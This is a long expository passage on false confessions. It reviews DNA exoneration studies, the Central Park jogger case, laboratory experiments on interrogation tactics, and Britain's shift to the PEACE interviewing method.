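Brandon Garrett, a law professor at the University of Virginia, studied contamination by examining DNA exonerees' confessions for details that supposedly only the culprit could have known. Because DNA tests had shown that the exonerees were innocent, Garrett concluded in *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010) that someone must have disclosed the details to them, most probably during the interrogation.

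Garrett later extended the study in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015), which covers 66 exonerees who had falsely confessed. Of their confessions, 62 contained such details. All but five of the 66 had been interrogated for more than three hours. In all but one of 14 trials in the newer cases, detectives denied under defence questioning that they had supplied the details. Ted Bradford, who was convicted of rape in Washington State, had testified, "The detail I got from the detectives."

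Police may feed a suspect facts deliberately, against their training, but Garrett thinks it can also happen by accident. During a long interrogation, officers suggest increasingly incriminating versions of the crime, and the suspect learns what they believe happened. The case table in Garrett (2010), in *Characteristics of Exoneree Confessions*, shows how a suspect's story can move closer to the evidence. Marcellius Bradford, a teenager in Illinois, first said that the victim had been hit with a brick, but in later statements he said it was a piece of concrete. He still got other details wrong, testifying that the victim had been found inside a car when the body was outside.

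Only a complete recording can show who mentioned a fact first, and Garrett found just one among the 66 cases. It shows California officers questioning Johnny Williams about a crime he said he could not remember. He told them, "If I did, I was high." They falsely claimed that they had him on surveillance video and that his DNA matched, and he eventually said, "I guess I did it." The officers had hoped he would supply details of the crime, but he knew none. His confession was one of the four that were uncontaminated.

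The 94 per cent contamination rate probably doesn't hold for false confessions in general. Garrett studied people who had been convicted, and a detailed confession is more likely to persuade a prosecutor and a jury than a vague one. Police and prosecutors may drop many of the vague ones early. His figures do show that checking a confession for inside knowledge does little to prevent a wrongful conviction when nobody has recorded how the suspect learned the details.

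### The Central Park jogger case

On the evening of 19 April 1989, a man dragged a young woman jogging in New York's Central Park into a ravine, raped her and beat her so badly that she lost nearly 80 per cent of her blood. The same evening, a large group of teenage boys was moving through the park, and some of them attacked a man, several cyclists and other joggers. Police had already arrested five boys over these attacks when two passers-by found the woman, shortly before one in the morning. She lay near where the boys had attacked the man and the cyclists, so detectives suspected them of the rape as well.

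Detectives questioned the boys they were holding, and others those boys named, through the night and the following day. Drizin and Leo report that five boys confessed to taking part in the rape: Raymond Santana and Kevin Richardson, both 14, Antron McCray and Yusef Salaam, both 15, and Kharey Wise, 16. Prosecutors had four of the confessions on video, and police testified that the fifth was oral. Nobody had recorded the hours of questioning before the confessions.

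The boys and their parents said officers had shouted at them, cursed them and called them liars. Several boys said police had described them as mere witnesses who could go home if they confessed. Wise said a detective had hit him. The officers denied any coercion, but one admitted he had lied to Salaam by saying the boy's fingerprints would be found on the victim's shorts. The judge believed the police and let the jury hear the confessions.

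If the boys' account is right, each of them had a reason to describe a rape in which others had done the worst. Welner and colleagues call this kind of statement a "leverage" false confession. Police tell a suspect that his companions have implicated him, and he admits to a smaller part because he thinks a complete denial is hopeless. Police can then use each such statement against the next suspect.

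The confessions did not fit together well. Wise made two video confessions that contradicted each other. The jury acquitted him of rape but convicted him of sexual abuse. The other boys all named Steve Lopez as a ringleader, but he never admitted to any part in the rape. Jermain Robinson, who had made a plea deal and stood to gain by implicating the others, walked prosecutors along the group's route through the park. The route led south towards the reservoir, away from the secluded place where the attack had happened. Robinson consistently denied knowing of any rape. DNA tests of semen from the victim's body and her sock matched none of the boys.

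Two juries convicted all five anyway. Jurors could watch teenagers describe a rape on video, in most cases with a parent present, and it was hard to see why the boys would invent it. The boys were also easy to suspect because other members of the group had attacked people that night. Prosecutors added that a hair on Richardson's clothing was consistent with the victim's. The five confessions also looked like independent evidence, although the same detectives had questioned the boys and could have carried an error from one confession to another.

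In January 2002 Matias Reyes, a serial rapist already in prison, told the authorities that he had attacked the woman alone. His DNA matched the semen on her sock. Newer tests indicated that the hair was probably not hers. The Manhattan District Attorney's office investigated for eleven months and found no connection between Reyes and the five. The office supported their request to overturn the convictions, and a judge granted it in December 2002.

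The New York City Police Department agreed with that outcome but disputed much of the reasoning, and it proposed several ways Reyes and the boys could all have taken part. DNA alone does not rule this out, because it identifies the source of the semen and not everyone who was there. The case for the boys' innocence also depends on the accounts of Reyes and Robinson and on the failure to find any link between Reyes and the group. Together these are strong evidence, but Drizin and Leo's claim that no one reasonably disputes innocence in their cases involves more judgement than the word "proven" suggests.

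Between June and August 1989, after police had obtained the five confessions, Reyes raped four other women and killed one of them. Kassin and colleagues cite a study of wrongful convictions of all kinds in which DNA had identified the real culprit. Of 109 culprits who had escaped arrest, 102 committed 337 further offences, including 43 homicides.

### What a confession does to the other evidence

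In 19 of the 66 cases Garrett examined, courts convicted defendants whom DNA tests had already excluded. Prosecutors explained the results away. In the Dixmoor case in Illinois, three teenagers confessed to raping and murdering a 14-year-old girl, but the semen did not come from any of the five defendants. The prosecutor suggested that the girl had had consensual sex with someone else before the murder. Twenty years after the crime, new tests linked the DNA to a convicted rapist who was two decades older than the boys and had no known connection to the girl. Juan Rivera's prosecutors made a similar argument about an 11-year-old victim, and a jury convicted him for the third time.

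Sometimes the confession changed to fit the DNA evidence. Jamie Lee Peterson confessed in Michigan to acting alone in a woman's murder. After police learned that the DNA was not his, he confessed to killing her with another man. In Damon Thibodeaux's case, which ended in a death sentence in Louisiana, investigators did no DNA testing on the grounds that his confession made it unnecessary.

Psychologists explain this as confirmation bias. Someone who believes a suspect is guilty gives more weight to evidence against him and finds reasons to dismiss the rest. Kassin and colleagues report that confessions can bias alibi witnesses, eyewitnesses and forensic examiners in this way. An alibi witness who hears that her friend has confessed may start to doubt that she saw him that evening. An examiner comparing two handwriting samples may see a match where he would otherwise have called the result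 uncertain.

A false confession is more damaging than a single piece of bad evidence because it can influence other evidence. A juror might think that a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by ten and a handwriting match multiplies them by five, and so multiply the odds by fifty. But if the examiner found the match only because he knew about the confession, the match adds nothing, and the correct figure is still ten. If the confession is also false, the juror has no evidence. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping confessions from witnesses and forensic examiners until they have given their own accounts.

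Confessions also lead to guilty pleas, after which no jury examines the evidence. Eighteen of Garrett's 66 exonerees pleaded guilty. Some had failed to get the confession excluded and may have seen no chance of winning at trial. Others agreed to testify against innocent co-defendants in return for a shorter sentence. According to Drizin and Leo, the pressure to plead guilty builds at every stage as police stop looking for other suspects, prosecutors bring heavier charges, bail becomes harder to get, and defence lawyers advise a deal.

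### The dispute over frequency

Paul Cassell, an American law professor, produced one of the few estimates of how often false confessions lead to wrongful convictions. In 1998 he multiplied the share of convictions that are wrong by the share of wrongful convictions that false confessions cause. Welner and colleagues give his result as about one in 30,000 convictions, or 33 in every million. (They also print it as 0.006 per cent, which would be nearly twice as many.)

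Richard Leo and the sociologist Richard Ofshe replied that no such calculation was possible because police did not record most interrogations, no organisation counted them, and most false confessions went unreported. Their objection is a good one, since the share of convictions that are wrong, the first number in the multiplication, is unknown. The estimate also covers only convicted people, and two-thirds of the confessors in Drizin and Leo's collection were not convicted. Even an accurate figure for convictions would therefore not show how often an interrogation makes an innocent person confess.

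Cassell also questioned whether Leo and Ofshe's confessors were innocent. Their 1998 study contained 60 cases, of which they called only 34 proven and the rest "probable" or "highly probable". Cassell had assumed in his earlier work that the confessors were innocent, but Cassell (1999) argued that this needed checking and concluded that nine of the 60 were guilty. Leo and Ofshe published a point-by-point rebuttal and accused him of quoting selectively. Even if he was right about all nine, 51 cases would remain. The dispute is one reason Drizin and Leo later used only proven cases.

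Welner and colleagues think Drizin and Leo were not selective enough. They say the 125 cases include false guilty pleas, accusations by third parties, and people who insist they never confessed, and that some entries rely only on news reports or defence lawyers' briefs. Drizin and Leo had already acknowledged that they found only newspaper stories for some cases. They had also said that they counted incriminating statements short of a full confession, such as admitting to being at the scene or describing a dream about the crime, because police and prosecutors treated them as confessions.

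That choice makes sense for a study of wrongful prosecutions, but it weakens the collection as evidence about why people confess. Someone who places himself at a crime scene may think he is clearing himself, which is a different decision from admitting to murder. Welner and colleagues' four tests of an undisputed false confession are almost the same as Drizin and Leo's, but the two sides disagree about how many cases pass them.

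Surveys of prisoners give much higher numbers. In a 2021 survey of Scottish prisoners, a third said they had falsely confessed to police at least once. Most of their offences were non-violent. More than 62 per cent said their main reason was to cover for somebody else, and only 4 per cent said they had wanted to end their contact with police. No one checked these claims, and some of the prisoners may have been lying. The survey also can't be compared with Cassell's estimate, because it counts false confessions over a lifetime, including those to minor offences that led to no conviction.

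Better figures may come from recordings, which about 30 American states now require for at least some interrogations. Recordings would show how many suspects confess and what the police did beforehand. Researchers would still have to find out separately which of those suspects were innocent.

Many of the people in this dispute have a professional stake in it. John E. Reid and Associates sells interrogation training and hosts the article by Welner and colleagues on its website. Michael Welner is a psychiatrist at The Forensic Panel, a private forensic consultancy. Cassell, a former federal prosecutor, has long campaigned against the Miranda rules on police questioning. On the other side, Drizin has represented people who say they confessed falsely, and Leo has often testified as an expert in such cases. Leo also co-wrote the 60-case study, the 125-case collection and the review by Kassin and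 colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Bad practice or a bad method

The Reid company blames false confessions on investigators who break its rules, and the archives give it some support. Reid's *Confession Contamination* (2013) presented Garrett's analysis of the first 250 DNA exonerations to the company's readers. In nearly every false confession, police had passed crime details to the suspect, which violates their training. An earlier edition of the Reid manual advised that interrogations should not usually last more than three hours, so Garrett used that as his threshold, and 61 of the 66 interrogations exceeded it. The manual also rules out using false evidence on a suspect who says he cannot remember, but officers did this in the recording of Johnny Williams.

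But contamination explains why a confession sounded convincing, not why the suspect agreed to make one. Welner and colleagues, who defend the company's teaching, say that it advises stopping after about four hours because further questioning usually wastes the investigator's time, so the limit was not mainly a protection for the innocent.

Some cases also involve tactics that the method permits. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. After several hours of accusations, a detective falsely told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. Tankleff then confessed, and was cleared 18 years later. The lie may have been decisive, since the confession came straight after it, but Tankleff was also young, in shock and worn down by hours of questioning. The archives don't record how often investigators break the same rules and get a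 true confession, or follow them and get a false one.

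## Laboratory experiments on false confessions

In a laboratory, researchers can tell a randomly chosen half of a group a lie like the one Marty Tankleff heard, then compare the two halves. They also know who is innocent, because they set up the experiment that way. In *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (2024), Catlin, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 29 such experiments, most of them on American college students. In 25 of the 29, the experimenter accused people of crashing a computer or cheating on logic problems.

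### The crashed computer

Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel published the earlier design in 1996, in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*. A student typed letters while another person read them aloud. The experimenter had warned the student not to touch the ALT key, saying it would crash the computer. The researchers had programmed the computer to crash, and when it did, the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first. The experimenter then asked them to sign a confession.

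The reader, who secretly worked for the researchers, said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had seen nothing. The share of students who signed a confession rose from 48 per cent without a witness to 94 per cent with one. The researchers also varied the pace of the reading, because people typing fast are less sure which keys they hit. Catlin and colleagues report that the rate ranged from 35 per cent for slow typing without a witness to 100 per cent for fast typing with one.

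Some students also came to believe the accusation. When another confederate asked them about it in private, 12 per cent of those without a witness accepted that they had hit the key, compared with 55 per cent of those with one. Some invented details of how they had done it, more often after fast typing with a witness than after slow typing without one. The experiment therefore produced both compliant and internalized false confessions.

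Other researchers have replicated the basic result. Redlich and Goodman replaced the witness with a fake computer printout and also tested participants aged 12 to 13 and 15 to 16. False evidence raised the number of confessions, and younger participants were more likely to sign. Kassin and colleagues cite another replication in which confessing supposedly cost the participant money.

Students in the computer study could easily have hit the key by accident without noticing. When Cole and colleagues accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, none confessed, even when a false eyewitness backed up the accusation. False evidence may therefore work in the computer study mainly because the students are already unsure. If so, the study is a good model for suspects who doubt their memory, as Peter Reilly did, but a poor one for suspects who are certain they did nothing. It also can't show whether a tactic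 increases true confessions as well as false ones, because every participant is innocent.

### Cheating on a test

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, dealt with both problems by accusing students of a deliberate act that only some had committed. Each student sat in a small, bare, windowless room with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. They solved some logic problems together and were supposed to solve others alone. In the guilty condition, the partner asked for help with one of the individual problems, and most students gave it. In the innocent condition, she didn't ask.

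The experimenter, who did not know which students had helped, then returned and said the two had given the same wrong answer. He said the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and he asked the student to sign a statement admitting to sharing answers. If the student refused, the experimenter repeated the script up to three more times.

He used minimization with some students. He was sympathetic, offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was", and suggested that signing was in their interest. He also offered some students a deal in which signing would settle the matter quickly and they would only have to come back for another session without credit. If they refused, he would call the professor in. Some students got both tactics and some got neither.

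| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Diagnosticity | Chance of guilt after a confession, if it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 66% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 56% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 53% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 34% |

Diagnosticity, the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones, fell each time the number of confessions rose. Compared with using neither tactic, using both nearly doubled the rate of true confessions but made false ones seven times as common. This is partly because almost half of the guilty students confessed without either tactic, so their rate could only about double before it reached 100 per cent. The rate among innocent students started at 6 per cent and had much further to rise.

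If an interrogator already using minimization on 100 guilty and 100 innocent students also offers the deal, he gets 6 more true confessions and 25 more false ones, so about four out of five of the extra confessions are false.

Minimization alone is harder to judge. Kassin and colleagues write that it raised the rate of false confessions "even more so" than the rate of true ones. That is correct in relative terms, since false confessions tripled and true ones did not quite double, but the true rate rose by 35 percentage points and the false rate by only 12. A police force that questioned mostly guilty people and checked every confession carefully might accept more false confessions in return for more true ones, but a force that stopped investigating once it had a confession should not.

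The exact ratios are uncertain because the groups were small. After exclusions, 296 students remained, about 37 in each of the eight groups, so the 6 per cent of innocent students who confessed without any tactic were about two people. One more confession among them would have cut the diagnosticity from 7.67 to less than 6. Russano and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the tactics' effects on guilty and innocent students. Diagnosticity can fall even without such a difference, because when a tactic puts about equal pressure on both groups, the guilty group's confession rate is already higher and has less room to rise.

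The researchers also excluded 18 students who did not do what their condition required, chiefly because they refused to help the partner. The guilty group therefore contained only people who had already gone along with one improper request, and who may also have been readier to sign. Including the 18 did not change the pattern. A later meta-analysis by Redlich and colleagues, which Catlin and colleagues summarise, found that keeping everyone in their assigned group shrank the gap between guilty and innocent people but did not remove it.

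Innocent students also felt more pressure to confess when the experimenter used minimization, rating it 5.24 out of 10 compared with 3.45 without it. Guilty students' ratings hardly changed. An innocent person has nothing to excuse, so he may notice only that the interrogator doesn't believe him, even if the interrogator thinks he is being kind.

### A promise of future proof

Some interrogators bluff by saying that evidence exists and will soon be tested, without claiming that it points to the suspect. This seems like a good way to separate the guilty from the innocent, because a guilty suspect should fear the test, while an innocent one should welcome it and keep denying.

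Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin tested the bluff in three experiments published in 2011. The first used the crashed computer. The experimenter told some students that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke, but she couldn't check the record until she found her professor, who had the password. Of the students who faced no tactic, 27 per cent signed a confession. A false witness raised this to 79 per cent and the bluff to 87 per cent. In another group the witness said that the student's hands had been nowhere near the key, and 36 per cent still signed.

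The second experiment repeated the bluff with 38 students and asked them afterwards why they had signed or refused. Perillo and Kassin report that the bluff raised confessions from 47 to 74 per cent. (Based on their total of 22 confessions, the first figure should be 42 per cent.) None of the students believed they had hit the key. One said he or she had expected the experimenter to check the record and see that it was untouched. In the third experiment, which used the cheating design, the experimenter said that a camera had filmed the session. Catlin and colleagues report that this also made innocent students more likely to confess.

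The innocent student correctly expects the record to clear him, but he wrongly assumes that his signed confession will then stop mattering. The bluff therefore leads him to see little risk in confessing for immediate relief.

Real suspects have reasoned in the same way. Police had interrogated Todd Johnson, an American, for 19 hours when they told him they had found blood in his car and would send it for DNA testing. He knew the blood could not be his wife's, but he confessed to killing her. He later said he was tired and thought the test would clear him. A court acquitted him. Jeffrey Deskovic also confessed after hearing that police would test DNA from the crime scene, and a jury convicted him even though the test excluded him.

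The effect doesn't depend on deception, because a suspect can draw the same conclusion from a true statement about a real test. A law against lying to suspects would therefore leave this risk in place.

The evidence for the bluff effect is mixed. The groups in the first experiment had only 13 to 15 students each. Wilford and Wells later used a similar story about camera footage in the cheating design and found no effect on confessions. John E. Reid and Associates objects in its *Research Review* that Perillo and Kassin invented a scenario that no authority on interrogation recommends. No manual advises an interrogator to demand a signature minutes after a computer crash, but some do recommend supporting a bluff with case files and other props, so the researchers did not invent the tactic itself.

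### Doctored video, lost sleep and memories of crimes

Nash and Wade (2009) used edited video, which is much more convincing evidence than a witness. Participants played a gambling game on a computer, and the researchers edited video of the session so that it appeared to show the participant taking money from the "bank" during a losing round. According to Kassin and colleagues, every participant confessed and most came to believe they had done it.

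A picture does not always have this effect. In a dissertation experiment, Wright showed participants false evidence as text, a photograph or both, or showed them none. Those who saw only the text were the most likely to confess, and those who saw only the photograph were no more likely to confess than those who saw no evidence. People may look at a photograph more critically, or moving pictures may have a different effect, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

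Frenda and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of sleep loss, which is common in long interrogations and hard to isolate in case files. They randomly assigned people to sleep through the night or stay awake, then ran the computer crash experiment in the morning. Those who had stayed awake were more likely to sign a false confession. Kassin and colleagues add that the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among people who said they were very sleepy.

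The comparison between the two groups is the better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to sleep or stay awake. Sleepiness also varied within each group, and people who report feeling very sleepy may differ in other ways from those who don't. One night awake at a university is also milder than what some suspects go through. Still, the experiment gives some support to the argument that the hours a suspect spends waiting without sleep matter, even if nobody is questioning him.

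Shaw and Porter (2015) led participants to remember committing crimes, including violent ones, that had never happened. Their experiment is closer than the computer-crash study to the case of Peter Reilly, who falsely remembered killing his mother. But Wade and colleagues (2018) recoded the results and found a lower rate of false memories.

The rate depends on what a coder counts as a memory. Someone may accept that he must have done something, as Reilly did at first, and even speculate about how, without remembering it. The difference may not matter much to a court, since either state of mind can produce a signed confession, but it matters a great deal for claims about how easily an interviewer can implant a memory.

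### Excuses heard as promises

The Reid company's rules assume that people can distinguish moral excuses from promises of leniency. Kassin and McNall (1991) tested this by editing the transcript of a real murder interrogation into three versions. In one, the detective promised leniency in return for a confession; in another, he blamed the victim but made no promise; in the third, he did neither. Each participant read one version and estimated the sentence the suspect would get. Those who read the version that blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than those who read the third version, as if the detective had explicitly promised leniency.

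Kassin and colleagues attribute this to how people process language. Someone who reads that "the burglar goes to the house" often remembers later that the burglar broke in. Readers infer what a sentence implies and then forget the actual wording. A suspect may likewise infer a lighter punishment that the interrogator implied but never stated.

Luke and Alceste (2020) found a somewhat different reason why people expect leniency. Their participants read an interrogation in which the detective promised leniency, offered a moral excuse or only asked about the evidence. The excuse made the crime seem less serious, and people who thought it less serious expected a shorter sentence. But they did not believe the detective had promised anything.

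So suspects can expect leniency, as the company's critics say, even if its investigators promise nothing. Courts punish a provoked killing less than a planned one, so a suspect who hears a detective describe the killing as provoked has some reason to expect a shorter sentence. A rule that covers only promises will not apply to that description.

Fallon and Snook (2021) found that people inferred leniency from minimization but still rated it as respectful, ethical and harmless. Judges and jurors who watch a recording may therefore also underrate the tactic's influence.

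The evidence on whether people actually confess is less consistent than the evidence on whether they expect a lighter sentence. In Klaver and colleagues' version of the computer crash experiment, with 219 students, those told "Don't worry. It was just an accident" were more than four times as likely to confess as those told how much damage they had done. Eastwood and colleagues used the cheating design and found that excuses produced significantly more false confessions than a conversational interview, without producing more true ones. But in Woestehoff's dissertation experiment, where the interrogator shifted blame onto the partner, excuses made no significant difference.

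The cheating study by Russano and colleagues can't settle the matter either. Minimization and an explicit deal had similar effects, which fits the idea that people heard the excuses as a promise of leniency. But the interrogator in the minimization condition also suggested that signing would be in the student's interest. Part of the effect may come from that suggestion, which goes beyond a moral excuse and which the Reid company's rules would probably forbid.

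### The experiments combined

The results of experiments with a few dozen students per group often differ by chance, so researchers pool them. Catlin and colleagues pooled 29 experiments in a review for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They sorted the questioning methods into three types. Accusatorial methods included false evidence, bluffs, excuses and questions that presumed guilt. Information-gathering methods used rapport and open questions. In direct questioning, the baseline, the experimenter asked whether the person had done it or asked for a signature.

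They compared the groups by odds ratios, which are the odds of confessing under one method divided by the odds under another, so 1 means no difference. They used a network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons. If some experiments compare accusation with direct questioning, and others compare rapport with direct questioning, their results can be combined to estimate how accusation compares with rapport. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

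| Comparison | Odds of a true confession | Odds of a false confession |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10), 12 studies | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02), 20 studies |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59), 5 studies | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78), 4 studies |
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05), 5 studies | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97), 7 studies |

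If half of guilty people and a tenth of innocent people confessed under direct questioning, these ratios would imply that accusatorial methods draw confessions from about 57 per cent of the guilty and 25 per cent of the innocent, and information-gathering methods from about 71 and 7 per cent. Diagnosticity would be 5 for direct questioning, 2.3 for accusatorial methods and 10 for information-gathering. These numbers show only the general pattern, because the starting rates are invented and the intervals are wide.

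In the review, information-gathering produced significantly more true confessions than direct questioning and significantly fewer false ones than accusation. Its advantage over accusation in true confessions just missed statistical significance, and its rate of false confessions did not differ significantly from that of direct questioning. The tests therefore support only half of the claim in the review's plain-language summary that information-gathering produces more true confessions and fewer false ones than both other methods. A police force that replaced accusation with direct questioning might avoid much of the added risk of false confessions, but would probably get fewer true ones than with information-gathering.

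Catlin and colleagues rate the certainty of the three significant findings as moderate. They rate it as low for the comparison of how accusation and information-gathering affect true confessions. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on GRADE, the usual system for grading medical and social evidence. They also found signs that small experiments with weak results on false confessions are missing from the literature, mainly in the comparison between accusation and direct questioning, so the ratio of 3.03 may be too high.

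The results for single tactics are less certain. False-evidence ploys roughly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning, and produced significantly fewer true confessions than information-gathering. In a single experiment by Smalarz and colleagues, guilty students were also less likely to confess after hearing about a false eyewitness than when the experimenter mentioned no witness. Minimization produced about four times the odds of a false confession compared with information-gathering, but no significant increase compared with direct questioning. The fourfold estimate rests largely on indirect comparisons, and the direct and indirect evidence in this part of the analysis conflicted.

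Researchers have counted more than 70 interrogation tactics, so the review's broad categories also group very different ones together. The review counted an experiment as information-gathering even if the interviewer did no more than build rapport first. Huang and Teoh compared two kinds of rapport and found that explaining the procedure and each person's role brought more true confessions than building a personal bond. Paton and colleagues, who falsely accused people of stealing a gift voucher, got more false confessions with a friendly interviewer than with a stern one. Friendliness may therefore not be why the better methods work.

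The review updates an earlier one of the same title by Meissner, Redlich and others (2012), whose search for studies ended in 2010. The earlier review found that accusatorial methods raised both true and false confessions compared with direct questioning. The update includes more than twice as many experiments, and the increase in true confessions is no longer statistically significant. Most of the other effects are also smaller, though all remain in the same direction. On a common scale, the effect of accusatorial methods on false confessions fell from 0.74 to 0.29, and the effect of information-gathering methods on true confessions fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

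The reviewers were not neutral. Meissner and Redlich worked on both reviews, and Meissner helped design the cheating study. Two other authors managed research for the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an American government body led by the FBI that promotes information-gathering methods. But the review team also included a specialist in meta-analysis who does not study interrogation, and readers can use the review's tables to see where its summary overstates the results.

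### Students and murder suspects

The Reid company says a researcher who arranges the variables can prove any hypothesis. This is wrong, since several experiments by critics of accusatorial methods found no effect. The company also says the bluff experiments illustrate the danger of generalising from the laboratory to real life. This objection is harder to answer, because a suspect who signs a murder confession may spend his life in prison, while a student who signs a statement about a logic problem may lose some course credit.

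Russano and colleagues accept that confession rates would probably be lower in real cases, but argue that the experiments are meant to reveal how particular tactics influence people, not how many suspects confess. Catlin and colleagues offer several reasons to think that the psychology is similar to that of real interrogations. Students in mock interrogations show physical signs of stress, which vary with the tactic, and say they don't feel free to leave. Most experimenters deceive them, so they believe the accusation is real. And when Houston and Russano changed the cheating study to threaten students with legal instead of academic consequences, the pattern of confessions was similar.

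These replies show that students take the accusation seriously, but a person facing a life sentence may not weigh relief against punishment in the same way. Ethics committees limit even the threats of legal trouble that experimenters can make, and the students can leave. When two students in the cheating study said they wanted to leave, the experimenter stopped at once.

These experiments also rarely use realistic interrogators, and only one of the 29 clearly used working practitioners. In that study, Wachi and colleagues had police officers question 234 men about cheating, and none of the 120 innocent men confessed under any method. This gives reason to doubt that laboratory rates of false confession carry over to police stations, although the innocent men were those who had refused when a confederate asked them to cheat, so they had already shown that they could resist pressure. Among the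 guilty men, rapport brought more confessions than direct questioning.

Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what makes real interrogation coercive. Students face a few minutes of scripted questions, while Darrel Parker and many of the confessors in Drizin and Leo's collection faced long hours of pressure. The higher stakes of a real interrogation should make people more reluctant to confess, but longer and harsher questioning should make them less reluctant. No experiment can show which effect is stronger, because no ethics committee would approve the test.

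This matters for diagnosticity as well as for the number of confessions. In the cheating study, minimization drew confessions from 81 per cent of guilty students and 18 per cent of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.5. Suppose that in a murder case the same tactic drew confessions from 40 per cent of the guilty and 2 per cent of the innocent. Diagnosticity would then be 20. If the figures were 20 and 10 per cent, it would be 2. Both pairs of numbers are invented, but the experiments can't rule out either. In field studies of real interviews, the stakes are genuine, but researchers seldom know for certain who is guilty.

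## Recorded interviews and surveys: how questioning without coercion performs

Britain largely abandoned accusatorial interrogation in the early 1990s and trained its police in a method called PEACE, which other countries have since copied. British officers record their interviews with suspects, so researchers can study the method in real criminal cases.

### Why Britain changed

In 1972 three youths in London, one of them an 18-year-old with a mental age of about eight, made false confessions after the killing of Maxwell Confait. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1975. The reforms that followed required police to record interviews with suspects.

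Two other cases then discredited the older methods. The Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six had gone to prison in 1975 for IRA pub bombings, largely because of confessions that they said police had extracted with violence and threats. Courts freed the four in 1989 and the six in 1991. Police had not taped those interrogations, but by then they were recording many others, and the criminologist John Baldwin studied 600 recorded interviews for the Home Office. He found little sign of skilled psychological manipulation. Many officers were badly prepared, nervous and already sure that the suspect was guilty, and few suspects changed their story because of anything an officer did.

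PEACE followed in 1992. Its name comes from the initials of its five stages.

1. Planning and preparation. The officer works out what he needs to learn, what evidence he has and where it came from.
2. Engage and explain. He tells the suspect what the interview is for and tries to put him at ease, for instance by asking how he would like to be addressed.
3. Account. The suspect tells his story without interruption. The officer then asks him to expand and clarify it, and only afterwards challenges the parts that conflict with other evidence.
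4. Closure. The officer summarises the account and lets the suspect correct it.
5. Evaluation. The officer considers what the interview has added to the investigation and how well he conducted it.

None of the stages depends on a confession. A denial is also useful because it gives the police a detailed account to check. A suspect who speaks first has less chance to learn details of the crime from the questions.

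Norwegian police adopted their own version of investigative interviewing in 2001, after false confessions in Norway. *A European-wide survey of police officers' beliefs and perceptions on suspect interviews* (Schell-Leugers, Vanderhallen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a man whom Norwegian police questioned for nearly 180 hours about his cousin's murder. He said he did not remember killing her, but "it must have been me because everyone says so." A court overturned his conviction in 1998.

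### Holding evidence back, or seeming to know it all

PEACE does not specify exactly when an officer should reveal his evidence. In the technique known as strategic use of evidence, the officer asks questions first and discloses the evidence later. A guilty suspect usually arrives with a plan to guess what the police know and to avoid or deny everything else. An innocent suspect tends to tell the whole story and trusts that people will believe it. If the officer opens with the evidence, the guilty suspect can build his story around it.

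Suppose a camera has filmed a suspect's car outside a burgled warehouse at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening. The officer begins with "Tell me everything you did on Tuesday evening." Without mentioning the camera, he then asks questions that would bring out any innocent explanation: "Did you drive anywhere?", "Does anyone else use your car?", "When were you last near the docks?" He waits for the answers before saying, "We have information that your car was near the docks that night." After the suspect responds, the officer adds, "A camera filmed it outside the warehouse at 9.40. How do you explain that?"

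A guilty suspect who claimed to have stayed at home has now contradicted the evidence, and if he then remembers a drive, he also contradicts himself. An innocent suspect who drove past the warehouse has probably already said so. In its review of the science, the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016) reports that the technique has exposed lies about past acts and future plans in experiments with single suspects and small groups. A contradiction is only a warning sign, since an innocent person may forget a journey or lie to hide an affair.

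In the Scharff technique, the questioner appears to know the story already. Hanns-Joachim Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for Germany in the Second World War, and his prisoners remembered friendly conversations in which they thought they had given little away. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg identified four parts to his approach. He was friendly, told long, detailed stories instead of asking many questions, gave the impression of knowing a great deal, and got new information by making claims for the prisoner to confirm or correct. This undermined three common ways of resisting: saying little, working out what the interrogator wants and withholding it, and not bothering to hide what the interrogator already knows.

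An interrogator questioning a member of a group planning an attack might say, "I know about the flat and who rented it, and I know you chose the shopping centre. I suppose it will be Saturday, when it's busiest." If the prisoner replies that nobody would be stupid enough to pick a Saturday, he has revealed information without answering a question.

The Gothenburg team tested this on volunteers who had learned some details of an invented bomb plot and had to decide how much to reveal. Those questioned this way gave more information than those asked direct questions, and they underestimated how much they had given. But the technique produced no more information than open-ended questions, so its main advantage over them may be that it hides what the interrogator wants to know. It also carries the risk that Schiemann saw in leading questions, since a frightened or obedient prisoner may agree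 with a false guess.

### What the recordings show

Colin Clarke and Rebecca Milne evaluated PEACE, the interviewing method Britain had adopted, for the Home Office in 2001. They found that interviews had improved somewhat since Baldwin's study, but that there was little difference between officers who had taken the course and those who had not. Untrained officers may have learned from their trained colleagues' example, or the effects of training may have faded without supervision.

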